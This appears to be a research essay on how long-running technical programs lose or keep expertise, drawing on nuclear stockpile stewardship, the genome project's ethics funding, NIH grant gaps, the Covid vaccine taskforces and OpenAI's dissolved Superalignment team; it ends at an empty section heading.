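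After the moratorium, the laboratories used an underground test to check how the radioactive decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen, affected aging weapons. They found they had severely underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

The recollections date from about thirty years later and come partly from people who wanted testing to continue, but the test result does not depend on anyone's memory. The staff had not noticed the gap in their knowledge. They had become more confident while relying on a mistaken model, and only a new test exposed the mistake. Designers now consider that problem well understood, though they say the weapons of the time were more forgiving than later ones.

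### The Stockpile Stewardship Program

Victor Reis, who took charge of the Department of Energy's weapons programs in August 1993, had to find a way to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests. *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020) credits him with a major role in creating the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Congress required in the defense act for fiscal year 1994. Under the program, the laboratories inspect aging weapons, run non-nuclear experiments and use computer models to judge whether the weapons would still work safely.

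In December 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body that advises on safety at the weapons sites, also formally recommended that the Department of Energy maintain access to people with weapons knowledge. The department replied with a plan to ensure that it could still dismantle, modify, assemble and test weapons safely (Department of Energy, 1994). The laboratories organized records of past designs and tests and interviewed retiring designers to capture what the records left out. The recommendation gave this work a safety purpose separate from the weapons' military value.

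In January 1996 the department began refurbishing weapons to last another 20 to 30 years. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts spending on this life extension program at about $2.1 billion from 2003 to 2008. Refurbishment gave designers and plant workers real parts to make and decisions to take, which an archive alone could not have provided.

### What the reviews found

Congress was worried about the workforce and ordered a study in its defense act for fiscal 1997. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral Henry Chiles, spent a year visiting laboratories, factories and universities. It found an aging workforce uncertain about the future, strong competition for technical staff, and shortcomings in the programs for passing on knowledge.

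The commission's first recommendation was that Congress and the administration keep telling staff that their mission would remain vital well beyond normal planning periods. The leaders of a crash program that has reached its only goal cannot honestly make that promise. The commission also asked the department for a detailed plan for producing replacement parts, because without one nobody could say how many workers the factories would need. It recommended hiring and training successors for the many people near retirement, giving contractors more freedom over personnel matters, and making more use of former employees.

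The safety board closed its own recommendation on April 27, 1999, eight weeks after the commission reported, according to the Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*. This ended a formal commitment to preserve knowledge, even though the commission had just found fault with how the department passed it on. The board's concern was narrower than the commission's, so the department may have done what the board asked without solving the problem that worried the commission.

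Two years later the Foster Panel (2001), a group of experts reviewing the stockpile, told the Senate about "deep morale and personnel problems", growing deficiencies in the factories and repeated delays. The contractors that run the laboratories and factories later had more success in finding staff, and GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) judged their strategies for recruiting and keeping workers with critical skills generally effective.

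There were about 10,200 of these workers in fiscal 2003, and GAO reported that 37 percent were over 51. Since the average retirement age was 60, many would reach it within ten years. If all of that 37 percent left over a decade and nobody else did, the yearly loss would average 3.7 percent of the original staff. That is about a quarter of the lowest turnover rate among contractors at NASA's Florida launch center around 1969, and slow enough for successors to work alongside the people they replace. But the figure covers all critical skills together, and a few retirements in one year could do far more damage in a specialty with only a few dozen experts.

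Still concerned, the Pentagon ordered a new study in the mid-2000s to build on the 1999 report and again put Chiles in charge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce*.

### The Fogbank case

The refurbishment of the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, showed what could happen when production stopped. The warhead needed a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had last made in quantity in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that manages the weapons, began the refurbishment in 2000, it identified Fogbank as one of the biggest risks.

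GAO explains that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The factory had stopped work in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

Los Alamos scientists later traced the trouble to an impurity in one of the ingredients. The finished material needed it, but the workers of the 1980s had not known that, and modern purification removed it. The new team could not have learned about the impurity from a complete record of what those workers knew, or from an expert brought back from retirement. They had to make the material, see it fail and investigate how it differed from the original.

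NNSA had a sensible three-part plan for relearning the process but carried out every part badly. It planned to build a new factory early enough for two years of trial production, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case the work failed. The new factory opened about a year late, partly because officials and the contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the program's manager had no authority to settle the dispute. The factory was the first new manufacturing building at Y-12 in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The agency stopped paying for work at the pilot plant in 2003 because other weapons had priority, then resumed in 2004. It left work on the substitute until late in the program.

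The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The delay complicated the Navy's plans for replacing warheads on its submarines. NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems, about 3 percent of its spending on life extension from 2003 to 2008, so relearning was expensive but affordable. By May 2009, an official said all the problems with Fogbank had been resolved, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

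The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected to that newspaper's suggestion that the delay confirmed fears of fading expertise, arguing that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of technical skill. The objection is half right. GAO states plainly that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank, and this loss created the problem that poor management then made more expensive. Officials knew of the loss seven years before the original deadline, and GAO thought they might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following their own plan.

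NNSA's earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. A review of that program cautioned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

### The B61 and the limits of computer models

In a second refurbishment, of the B61 bomb, managers relied on models to save time. The laboratories and factories said they needed until September 2008 to finish the first bomb, but the agency set a date of June 2006. To meet it, GAO reports, managers assumed that computer analysis would produce a sound design and that a physical test would confirm it, so the schedule left no time for a failed test.

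Some tests failed. The Air Force and the Livermore reviewers checking Los Alamos's work both recommended a delay and more testing, but NNSA went ahead with full production. It agreed to additional tests only in December 2007 and planned to finish them after the bombs were back in service. The reviewers still had enough expertise to recognize the problem, but they could not stop production, just as the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing could not make managers investigate it.

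The Air Force officer responsible for daily oversight had neither the technical nor the managerial background for the job. He did not warn the Air Force about the missing tests until most of the testing was over. Recruitment at the laboratories could not make up for a weak reviewer at the Air Force, their customer.

The B61 also shows how written requirements can outlast the conditions they were written for. NNSA tried to develop a new plastic because the old one did not perform under certain conditions set out in the 1960s. The armed forces no longer used the bomb under those conditions, but they took two years to tell the agency and two more to change the requirement. The effort added $11 million to the cost. In the end the agency, which no longer knew how to replace the original material, took it from B61s that were being dismantled.

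### Staffing by 2026

The laboratories grew again as the United States returned to making weapons parts. Time reported during the Biden administration that Los Alamos had a record 17,273 workers and an annual budget of $4.6 billion, 130 percent more than five years earlier. These figures cover the whole laboratory, so they don't show how many people could judge whether an aging weapon was safe.

Hardly anyone who finished training as a weapons designer while nuclear testing continued can still be working. Someone who started at 27 and had finished ten years of training by 1992 would have turned 60 by 2015. The country is therefore well into the experiment that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, although the interruption is less complete than the one they had in mind because design studies, refurbishment and hiring have continued. But it has gone 34 years without the kind of test that exposed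 the mistakes of the first moratorium.

Los Alamos now treats passing on knowledge as a task in itself. In *Transforming learning*, Gibson (2026) explains that universities can teach nuclear physics, but the laboratory has to teach how the weapons work because so much of it is classified. New employees cannot begin this training until they have security clearances. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) stresses mentoring and "the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge" that manuals and databases don't contain. This is the laboratory's own publicity, so it is better evidence of what managers value than of how well trainees perform.

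Manufacturing seems to have suffered more than design. At a meeting on weapons production, laboratory and factory leaders described rebuilding capabilities that had largely disappeared after the Cold War, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* Designers had kept some of their practice by assessing existing weapons each year, but factory workers had no comparable way to practice making parts that nobody ordered for decades.

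NNSA's federal staff have had less job security than the contractors' employees who design and build the weapons. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed some of them, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that October, the agency put about 1,400 people, most of its federal workforce, on unpaid leave. Both episodes mainly affected the officials who oversee the contractors.

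### What hazard-finding needs besides documents

The weapons designers testified mostly about making a bomb explode as intended, which is not safety work. But the same people also had to decide whether an aging or damaged weapon was dangerous. A senior figure at Los Alamos imagined inspectors finding, twenty years later, that a stored weapon looked different, and asking the laboratory, "is this still safe, and would it work if needed?" He wondered whether they could rely on the answer.

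Old test data were the easiest part of this knowledge to keep and use. Designers adopted a new computer model only after it had reproduced the results of earlier tests, so the data could reveal errors made by people who had never seen an explosion. Records of accidents and near misses could help safety staff in the same way, if someone saves the measurements as well as the conclusions. But most nuclear tests recorded only the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time. A model could match that result for the wrong reasons and then fail under different conditions. Stored data therefore protect better against repeating a known failure than against a new kind of failure.

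Documents preserve what their writers knew was important, such as the parts of a system, the steps in a procedure and the faults that earlier staff found. The Fogbank records did not include the value of an impurity that nobody had noticed, and the B61's written requirement stayed in force after the reason for it had gone. Naval Reactors' practice of recording why each requirement exists would help with outdated requirements like the B61's, but not with unnoticed factors like the Fogbank impurity. Keeping samples of old materials, or the old machines themselves, gives later investigators something to examine when the written record is incomplete.

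Computer models pass on their builders' expertise, along with any mistakes the builders made. They are most useful when someone remembers where they have failed. The 1958 testing moratorium suggests that people can forget these failures within a few years if senior staff leave and nothing contradicts the model.

Deciding whether an unexpected change matters depends most on practice. Stewardship preserved some of that practice because the weapons remained, and inspectors kept taking them apart and bringing designers real defects to assess. Safety staff whose system has been shut down would lose this practice as well. They could still study old cases, but they would already know the outcomes.

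Checking a safety judgment also takes more than one competent group. Before 1992, each weapons laboratory validated its own designs, and a nuclear test could prove it wrong. After testing stopped, the Department of Energy wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to check each other's weapons independently. The Chiles Commission found that the laboratories had made considerable progress in cooperating but still had difficulty sharing weapons information. The arrangement depends on keeping two expert staffs, which managers under pressure to save money may see as duplication.

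In 1993, 22 current and former leaders of Los Alamos met to discuss the laboratory's future. Some worried less about losing the ability to certify weapons than about people continuing to certify them without it. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. The same speaker said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up the ability to design and certify nuclear weapons.

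## Genome and vaccine programs, 1990–2026

The Human Genome Project was the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Unlike the nuclear weapons program, it left behind data that needed no inspectors. Its American leaders reserved a share of the budget for research on the harm that genetic knowledge might do.

### The genome project's reserved share

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, announced in October 1988 that the NIH would pay scholars to study the "ethical, legal, and social implications" of genetics, a field still called ELSI. He did so at the press conference that introduced him as head of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project. The announcement was unexpected, according to *Adapt or perish?*, an article on research funding, and it made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics. American states had once sterilized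 people in the name of eugenics, and insurers or employers might now turn away anyone whose genes predicted an illness. ELSI research covers social harm, not accidents, so the program is a better test of reserving a share of a budget than of safety engineering.

*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces how this research was funded. The NIH's genome center began by giving it 3 percent of its budget and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main American sponsor, had no reserved share until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. Gore said the choice "will be a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not", and the department committed 3 percent. In June 1993 Congress wrote the NIH's share into law through the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act,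 which required the genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ethical and legal issues. Francis Collins replaced Watson as director that year, so the share no longer depended on Watson, whose idea it had been.

The ethics program continued long after the genome project had completed the sequence. By the end of fiscal 1999, the NIH had spent more than $58 million on it and the Department of Energy $18.2 million, a combined average of just under $8 million a year. From 2018 to 2021, the NIH alone spent almost $22 million a year, well above the earlier average even after adjusting for inflation. In each of those four years, the program received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the institute's research grants budget, so managers were treating the legal minimum as roughly the right amount.

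The wording of the law explains much of this. It tied the share to the genome center's budget rather than the project's. In 1997 the center became a permanent institute, which later worked on bringing genetics into medical practice. The percentage did not apply to the Department of Energy, which eventually closed its program. The comparison is imperfect because genetics was a sideline for the department and its ethics program had only one staff member in 2000.

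A reserved share shrinks in proportion when a legislature cuts the whole budget, but it makes long-term training possible. In 2020 about $4 million, or 18 percent of the ethics budget, went to training new researchers. Other countries copied the method, including the Netherlands, which set aside 4 percent of a genomics fund in 2001, and Norway, where some biotechnology programs reserve between 2 and 5 percent.

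### Whether the ethics research influenced decisions

Critics have long complained that the money produced scholarship and changed little. Watson's own remarks give them some support. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the program's working group, reported that he once said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He named the former child star Shirley Temple Black as his ideal chair, so he may have been joking. But *Grand Challenges in Global Health* also quotes him as saying of the program that "it kept us from being attacked", and people inside and outside the project saw the ethics money as a political tax he was willing to pay.

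The program's original goals included developing policy options as well as scholarship, according to *We have never been ELSI researchers*, an article that defends the field against its critics. The working group, which began in 1990, set up task forces on insurance and privacy and could act almost like an independent commission.

That independence did not last. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics, and Andrews resigned in protest, accusing the genome center of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced her temporarily, wanted the group to be independent of the center and thought 5 percent was absurdly little. "What about 50:50?" he asked. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission.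 He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then ordered an outside review. The reviewers found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group had stopped working.

Dolan and colleagues let the reader decide whether Collins meant to end the group. On a kinder reading, the review moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it, such as a committee that advised the health secretary on genetics. Few of these bodies were truly independent of the NIH's priorities, and the genetics committee's successor lasted only until 2011. The research grants continued throughout. In 2005 the program's own advisers wrote that a grants program inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of presenting policy recommendations effectively. The law protected the grant money but did not require anyone to act on the results. NASA's safety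 offices had the opposite problem, since the rules gave them duties but they depended on project managers for funds.

Defenders answer with a list of results. The insurance task force sent its recommendations to the White House group on health reform in 1992. That reform failed, but a 1996 law kept insurers from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in someone who was not ill. Defenders also credit the field with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics' gene patents, and to the NIH's rules on sharing genomic data. Dolan and colleagues write as members of the field, and an act of Congress has many causes, so nobody can say how much credit the field deserves. Still, such specific examples make it hard to claim that the research had no influence. Some of the clearest early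 examples came from the working group's task forces, which suggests that having a body with a policy role helped.

Their second reply is that critics expect the wrong thing of a research program. Before the program existed, there was almost no literature to draw on in thinking about the social effects of a new technology. Dolan and colleagues would leave national policy to agencies outside the NIH, but they want research funders to make someone clearly responsible for taking findings to decision-makers.

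### The NIH after its budget doubled

When Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, it gave an agency with an open-ended mission a temporary goal. Funding rose from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, and the size and speed of the increase surprised most biomedical scientists. Growth then slowed sharply. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* puts the budget at about $31 billion in the early 2010s, 14 percent more than in 2003, but consumer prices had risen by more than a fifth.

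Universities expanded during the boom and trained more scientists. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* explains that by the end of the boom, researchers were asking for far more money than the NIH had, and that the recession that began in 2008 and the federal budget cuts of 2013 widened the gap. The success rate of investigators' own grant proposals fell from about 30 percent in 2000 to about 15 percent by 2015. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* attributes this partly to the growing number of researchers and partly to a shift of money toward contracts and the NIH's own laboratories.

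Someone who submits three grant proposals, each with an independent 30 percent chance of success, has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of winning at least one. If each proposal has a 15 percent chance, that falls to 39 percent.

New grants can fall sharply when a budget stops growing. Suppose that every grant lasts four years and costs the same each year, and that the budget has been growing by 15 percent a year, roughly the pace of the doubling. In the last year of growth, the agency can pay for new grants with both the budget increase and the money freed by expiring grants. In the first flat year, it has only the money from expiring grants, which began four years earlier, when the agency was making fewer of them. The number of new grants therefore falls to 1/1.15³ of the previous year's, a drop of about a third. This affects new applicants immediately, but current grant holders only when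 their grants run out.

Awards did move toward senior scientists, but the doubling and its end can't fully explain the shift. The average age of scientists leading NIH projects rose steadily from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008, and the age at which an American won a first major grant had risen from 34 to 42 since the 1970s (Jeang 2007, *The young, not-so-young, and the 2007 Retrovirology Prize*). Both trends began long before the doubling started in 1998, and the extra money evidently failed to reverse them. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling mixed and argues that Congress should pair any future increase with experiments and evaluation to find out which ways of spending it work.

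### What a late grant does to a laboratory

A laboratory can lose people during a funding gap even when its grant is eventually renewed. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories that had successfully renewed an R01, the NIH's standard large research grant, so the results do not simply reflect weak laboratories failing. An R01 usually lasts four or five years. In about a fifth of the renewals between 2005 and 2018, more than 30 days passed between the end of the old funding and the start of the new, and half of these gaps lasted 88 days or longer.

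The researchers used payment records from 33 universities to identify who worked in each laboratory, and tax records to find what jobs those people held later. They measured how outcomes changed for staff after a funding interruption, then subtracted the change over the same period for staff whose funding arrived on time. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession. The sample included about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that relied on a single R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one.

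In laboratories with only one grant, a funding interruption made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while professors' employment did not change. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had not lapsed. In laboratories with several grants, interruptions had no detectable effect on jobs or pay.

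The average single-grant laboratory had about eight people, so 3 points is roughly one extra departure for every four interrupted laboratories. This understates the loss to teams because it leaves out people who took another American job, whose departure hurts a team just as much. One laboratory head told the researchers that a technician had already started a new post by the time the money came.

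The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have fared alike. In support of this, the interrupted single-grant laboratories had been publishing about 12 papers a year, against nine for the others, and the effect appeared only among the people one would expect to be vulnerable. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Universities sometimes lend money to cover a gap, but a grants administrator said they do so more readily for equipment than for salaries. A second grant protected staff, but the promise of eventual renewal did not. Safety researchers waiting for a government to decide what follows a finished program would be in a weaker position than these laboratories, because nobody could assure them of renewal.

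The NIH disrupted its own grant-making in fiscal 2025. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) found that members of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine received about as much total NIH funding as the year before but won fewer awards in open competition. Established scientists usually have several grants and can absorb the loss of one, but most newcomers need a first R01 to start a laboratory. The NIH extended the period during which a scientist counts as early-stage, which lets people apply again under easier terms but doesn't pay their staff in the meantime.

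### How the two vaccine programs ended

In the spring of 2020 the American and British governments each started a crash program for Covid-19 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defense departments ran together, involved hundreds of officials and invested more than $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in Rappler. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began that April inside the business department, with staff from the civil service, companies and universities. It later served as a model for the country's AI taskforce.

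The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) records that the taskforce estimated any single vaccine had a 5 to 10 percent chance of being safe and effective, so it secured access to seven. If their chances were independent, there was a 30 to 52 percent chance that at least one would work. The first patient outside a trial received a dose on December 8, 2020, eight months after the taskforce began. By September 2022, six of the seven had British approval.

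Neither program closed at that point, because people still needed doses, and later boosters. What happened afterward depended on the kind of work:

| Work | Who did it during the emergency | Who had it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| US vaccine development and supply | Operation Warp Speed | Health department, by the end of 2021 |
| UK vaccine supply | Vaccine Taskforce | UK Health Security Agency, from October 2022 |
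| UK manufacturing capacity | Vaccine Taskforce | Office for Life Sciences, from October 2022 |
| US vaccine safety monitoring | Existing health agencies | The same agencies |
| UK vaccine safety monitoring | Existing medicines regulator | The same regulator |

In the United States, the health and defense departments agreed in April 2021 to dissolve the program, by then called the Countermeasures Acceleration Group, before the end of the year. The handover met its official milestones, but GAO found that the health department had no strategy for meeting the needs it had identified when it assessed its workforce's capabilities. The health department could take over the work of the military's planners and logistics staff, but not the staff themselves, who belonged to the defense department. In early 2022 it set up a coordination office to make the emergency arrangements permanent.

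Factories were harder to maintain than offices. Before the pandemic, the health department had paid for plants to make vaccines and drugs in an emergency. GAO's later review of that program, summarized in CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*, explains that products for rare disasters have no general commercial market, so large drug companies have little reason to keep investing in them. A government that wants this capacity between emergencies has to keep paying for it.

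### The argument over Britain's lost expertise

The Vaccine Taskforce had broader goals than Apollo. Its third formal objective was to strengthen Britain's ability to develop and make vaccines in the Covid-19 pandemic and future ones, and the taskforce invested over £405 million in manufacturing. Its leaders also proposed a permanent National Vaccines Agency to oversee manufacturing, clinical trials and new vaccines, in a paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). NASA's leaders had put off decisions about what would follow Apollo to protect the Moon landing, whereas the taskforce sent ministers a full set of recommendations in December 2020, the month of the first vaccinations.

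Ministers did not create the agency or publish the recommendations. In February 2022 the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* reported that the departments had not yet worked out a long-term model for vaccination because, they said, the pandemic was still too uncertain. That was a reasonable excuse while the Omicron variant was spreading, and the auditors accepted that the uncertainty was real. But they urged the departments to decide in good time who should take over the new roles of the taskforce, which closed that September.

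Clive Dix, a former chair of the UK Vaccine Taskforce, told members of Parliament in January 2024 that there had been "a complete demise" of the work to prepare for the next pandemic (Sample, 2024, *UK less prepared for pandemic than pre-Covid, former vaccine chief warns*). Kate Bingham, the taskforce's first chair, told The Independent she was "baffled" by the sale of a state-funded vaccine manufacturing center near Oxford to Catalent, an American company that then mothballed it. She also said that ministers had ignored advice to put someone with deep experience of pandemic preparation in charge of the taskforce's successor unit.

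Ian McCubbin, who had advised the taskforce on manufacturing, understood why the center was for sale, since it was very expensive to run and had nothing to do between pandemics. According to The Press and Journal, he still thought mothballing it was a mistake because it would have been "a nucleus around which other expertise could gather". His argument applies to more than vaccines. A working site gives specialists a reason to stay near one another, a benefit its owner may overlook when the building is idle.

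The UK Health Security Agency took a different view, telling the inquiry that it now brings together expertise from several earlier bodies, including the taskforce (UKHSA, 2025). But days before the financial year began in April 2022, the new agency still had no settled budget. At the Public Accounts Committee's *Roll out of the COVID:19 vaccine programme* (2022) hearing, an MP said that about 1,000 management consultants had made up 10 percent of its workforce the previous October. Its chief executive, Jenny Harries, replied that it needed temporary specialists to keep complex systems running until it could hand them over safely. Most of this concerned Covid testing rather than vaccines, and it predated the transfer from the taskforce, but it meant that the taskforce's duties went to an organization still absorbing other duties.

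In February 2024, nearly a year and a half after that transfer, Harries told a Commons committee that she had not previously seen the taskforce's recommendations, according to The BMJ. The committee had just published them after Dix supplied a copy. She said her agency would create "something similar" over the next few months. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since the former leaders were defending their own plan and Harries her own agency. They were also partly talking about different things. The agency had taken over buying vaccines and clearly continued to do so, while the critics cared most about inventing and manufacturing them. Even so, it is hard to argue that the agency had absorbed the taskforce's experience when the agency's head had not seen its recommendations.

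Manufacturing later partly recovered. Moderna, an American maker of mRNA vaccines, opened a center in Britain in September 2025 under a ten-year partnership with the government, and regulators authorized it to supply British-made Covid vaccines, according to a timeline in the New Statesman. But a center based on one company's technology does not address Dix's objection that the country relied on too narrow a range of vaccines.

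In December 2024 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee proposed a "peacetime vaccines taskforce", which would keep British teams and suppliers at work by buying vaccines for outbreaks around the world. The weapons laboratories keep their skills in use in a similar way, by refurbishing old warheads. The committee had heard that one of the few British facilities able to make a first batch of vaccine for clinical trials still depended on irregular grants. It also asked for a Chief Vaccines Officer and warned that there was "no guarantee" that Britain could repeat its success (Cozier, 2024, *Concerns raised about UK vaccine manufacture capability*).

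The public inquiry reached a similar view in April 2026, more than five years after the taskforce made its own recommendations. Its chair, Heather Hallett, recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she also wanted officials to be able to set up specialist taskforces quickly in the next emergency. She wrote of the capability that Britain had at the start of the pandemic, "We must not allow it to wither." The government promised to consider her findings (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

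### Who kept checking that the vaccines were safe

Safety monitoring had a less eventful history because neither crash program ran it. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency approved each vaccine and then monitored it for side effects, as it does for every medicine. The agency still had this job after the taskforce closed, and the monitoring was still needed because people were still receiving the vaccines.

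The regulator and the government's outside advisers could also change what the program did. In 2021, after reports of rare blood clots, the committee that advises on vaccination recommended that people under 40 preferably be offered an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine. The National Audit Office found that officials redirected 4.5 million doses to other countries and wrote off about 1.9 million that had already reached local sites. Officials therefore put safety advice ahead of schedule and cost during an emergency, which NASA often failed to do. Neither the regulator nor the committee reported to the people responsible for buying the vaccine. Ministers had also bought several vaccines, so they could follow the advice without halting the campaign.

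Hallett concluded that the system had identified safety concerns quickly and monitored them. The regulator had kept its staff and authority, but she found a gap in its information. She recommended giving regulators access to up-to-date patient data from the whole country so that they could spot problems sooner.

Some of the research on how to use the vaccines did depend on the taskforce. It paid for trials that mixed different vaccines, a comparison of seven vaccines as boosters, and a study meant to provide guidelines for pregnant women. It also put £33.6 million into a project that deliberately infected 36 healthy young volunteers with the virus to prepare for faster vaccine tests. Universities and the health service did much of the work, so the researchers had employers to return to, much as professors on wartime contracts did. But the taskforce, which had chosen the questions and found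 the money, no longer existed. The proposed National Vaccines Agency would have overseen such trials.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had run a national system for reporting vaccine side effects since 1990. The system did not depend on Warp Speed's funding or deadline, so it continued after Warp Speed closed in 2021. Later governments can still cut or change permanent agencies. In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA and 2,400 at the CDC. It said the FDA cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but the total does not show what happened to the staff who study side effects. In June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccine use.

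In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Operation Warp Speed had paid for mRNA vaccines five years earlier, and they had worked. The department said it was ending the projects because it doubted how well these vaccines protect against respiratory infections, so the decision reflected a change in the government's view of the technology, not the completion of a goal.

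## AI safety teams and institutes, 2023–2026

In 2023 OpenAI gave a new safety team a goal and a four-year deadline, and the British and American governments each set up a body to test the most capable AI models. The evidence on these three groups covers barely three years, and much of what outsiders know about OpenAI comes from anonymous employees. None of the three reached a final goal and then had to find a new one, but all had to cope with leaders who changed their priorities, and they fared very differently.

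### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Superalignment team was a small goal-defined program. Its task was to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, which means getting them to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

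The usual way of training a model to behave well relies on people judging its answers, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail once a model was much smarter than its judges. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its training. The team would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check that its tests caught them. Sutskever and Leike added in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing other experts that they had solved it.

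OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. AI research needs large numbers of specialized chips, so the promise was like reserving a share of a budget, though it was much weaker than the genome project's ethics share, which Congress had written into law. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

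The promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power, which shrinks as a share of a growing company's total. Suppose that OpenAI's computing power doubled every year. The team's share of each year's total would then have been:

| Year | OpenAI's computing power (2023 = 1) | If the team got 20% of the 2023 amount every year | If it got 5% of the 2023 amount every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 5% |
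| Second | 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 4 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Fourth | 8 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The announcement was also slightly unclear about who would receive the computing power. Its opening lines tied the computing power to the new team, but a later passage dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said many teams were expected to contribute. The genome law avoided both problems by specifying a minimum percentage of one institution's annual budget.

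### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

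The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. A share that small in the first year would not have broken the promise if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth, but the company dissolved the team after ten months.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about when it became serious. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Another said the shortage had troubled the team from the start.

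After Altman's return, Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources thought he was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough influence to win it computing power. Unlike Superalignment, the share of the genome project's budget set aside for ethics gained legal protection. It had also begun as one leader's idea, James Watson's, but Congress made it law in 1993, the year after he resigned.

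### Why OpenAI dissolved the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep growing with the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop" more than on theoretical work on making future models safe.

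Their reply largely describes safety assurance, whereas Superalignment did safety research. There is a reasonable case for their approach, since testing real systems teaches a great deal and Superalignment's own plan relied on experiments with existing models. But Superalignment's leaders had founded the team because they expected existing methods to fail on much more capable systems, which might be years away. OpenAI closed that team while continuing to test the products it was about to sell.

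### Where its people and research went

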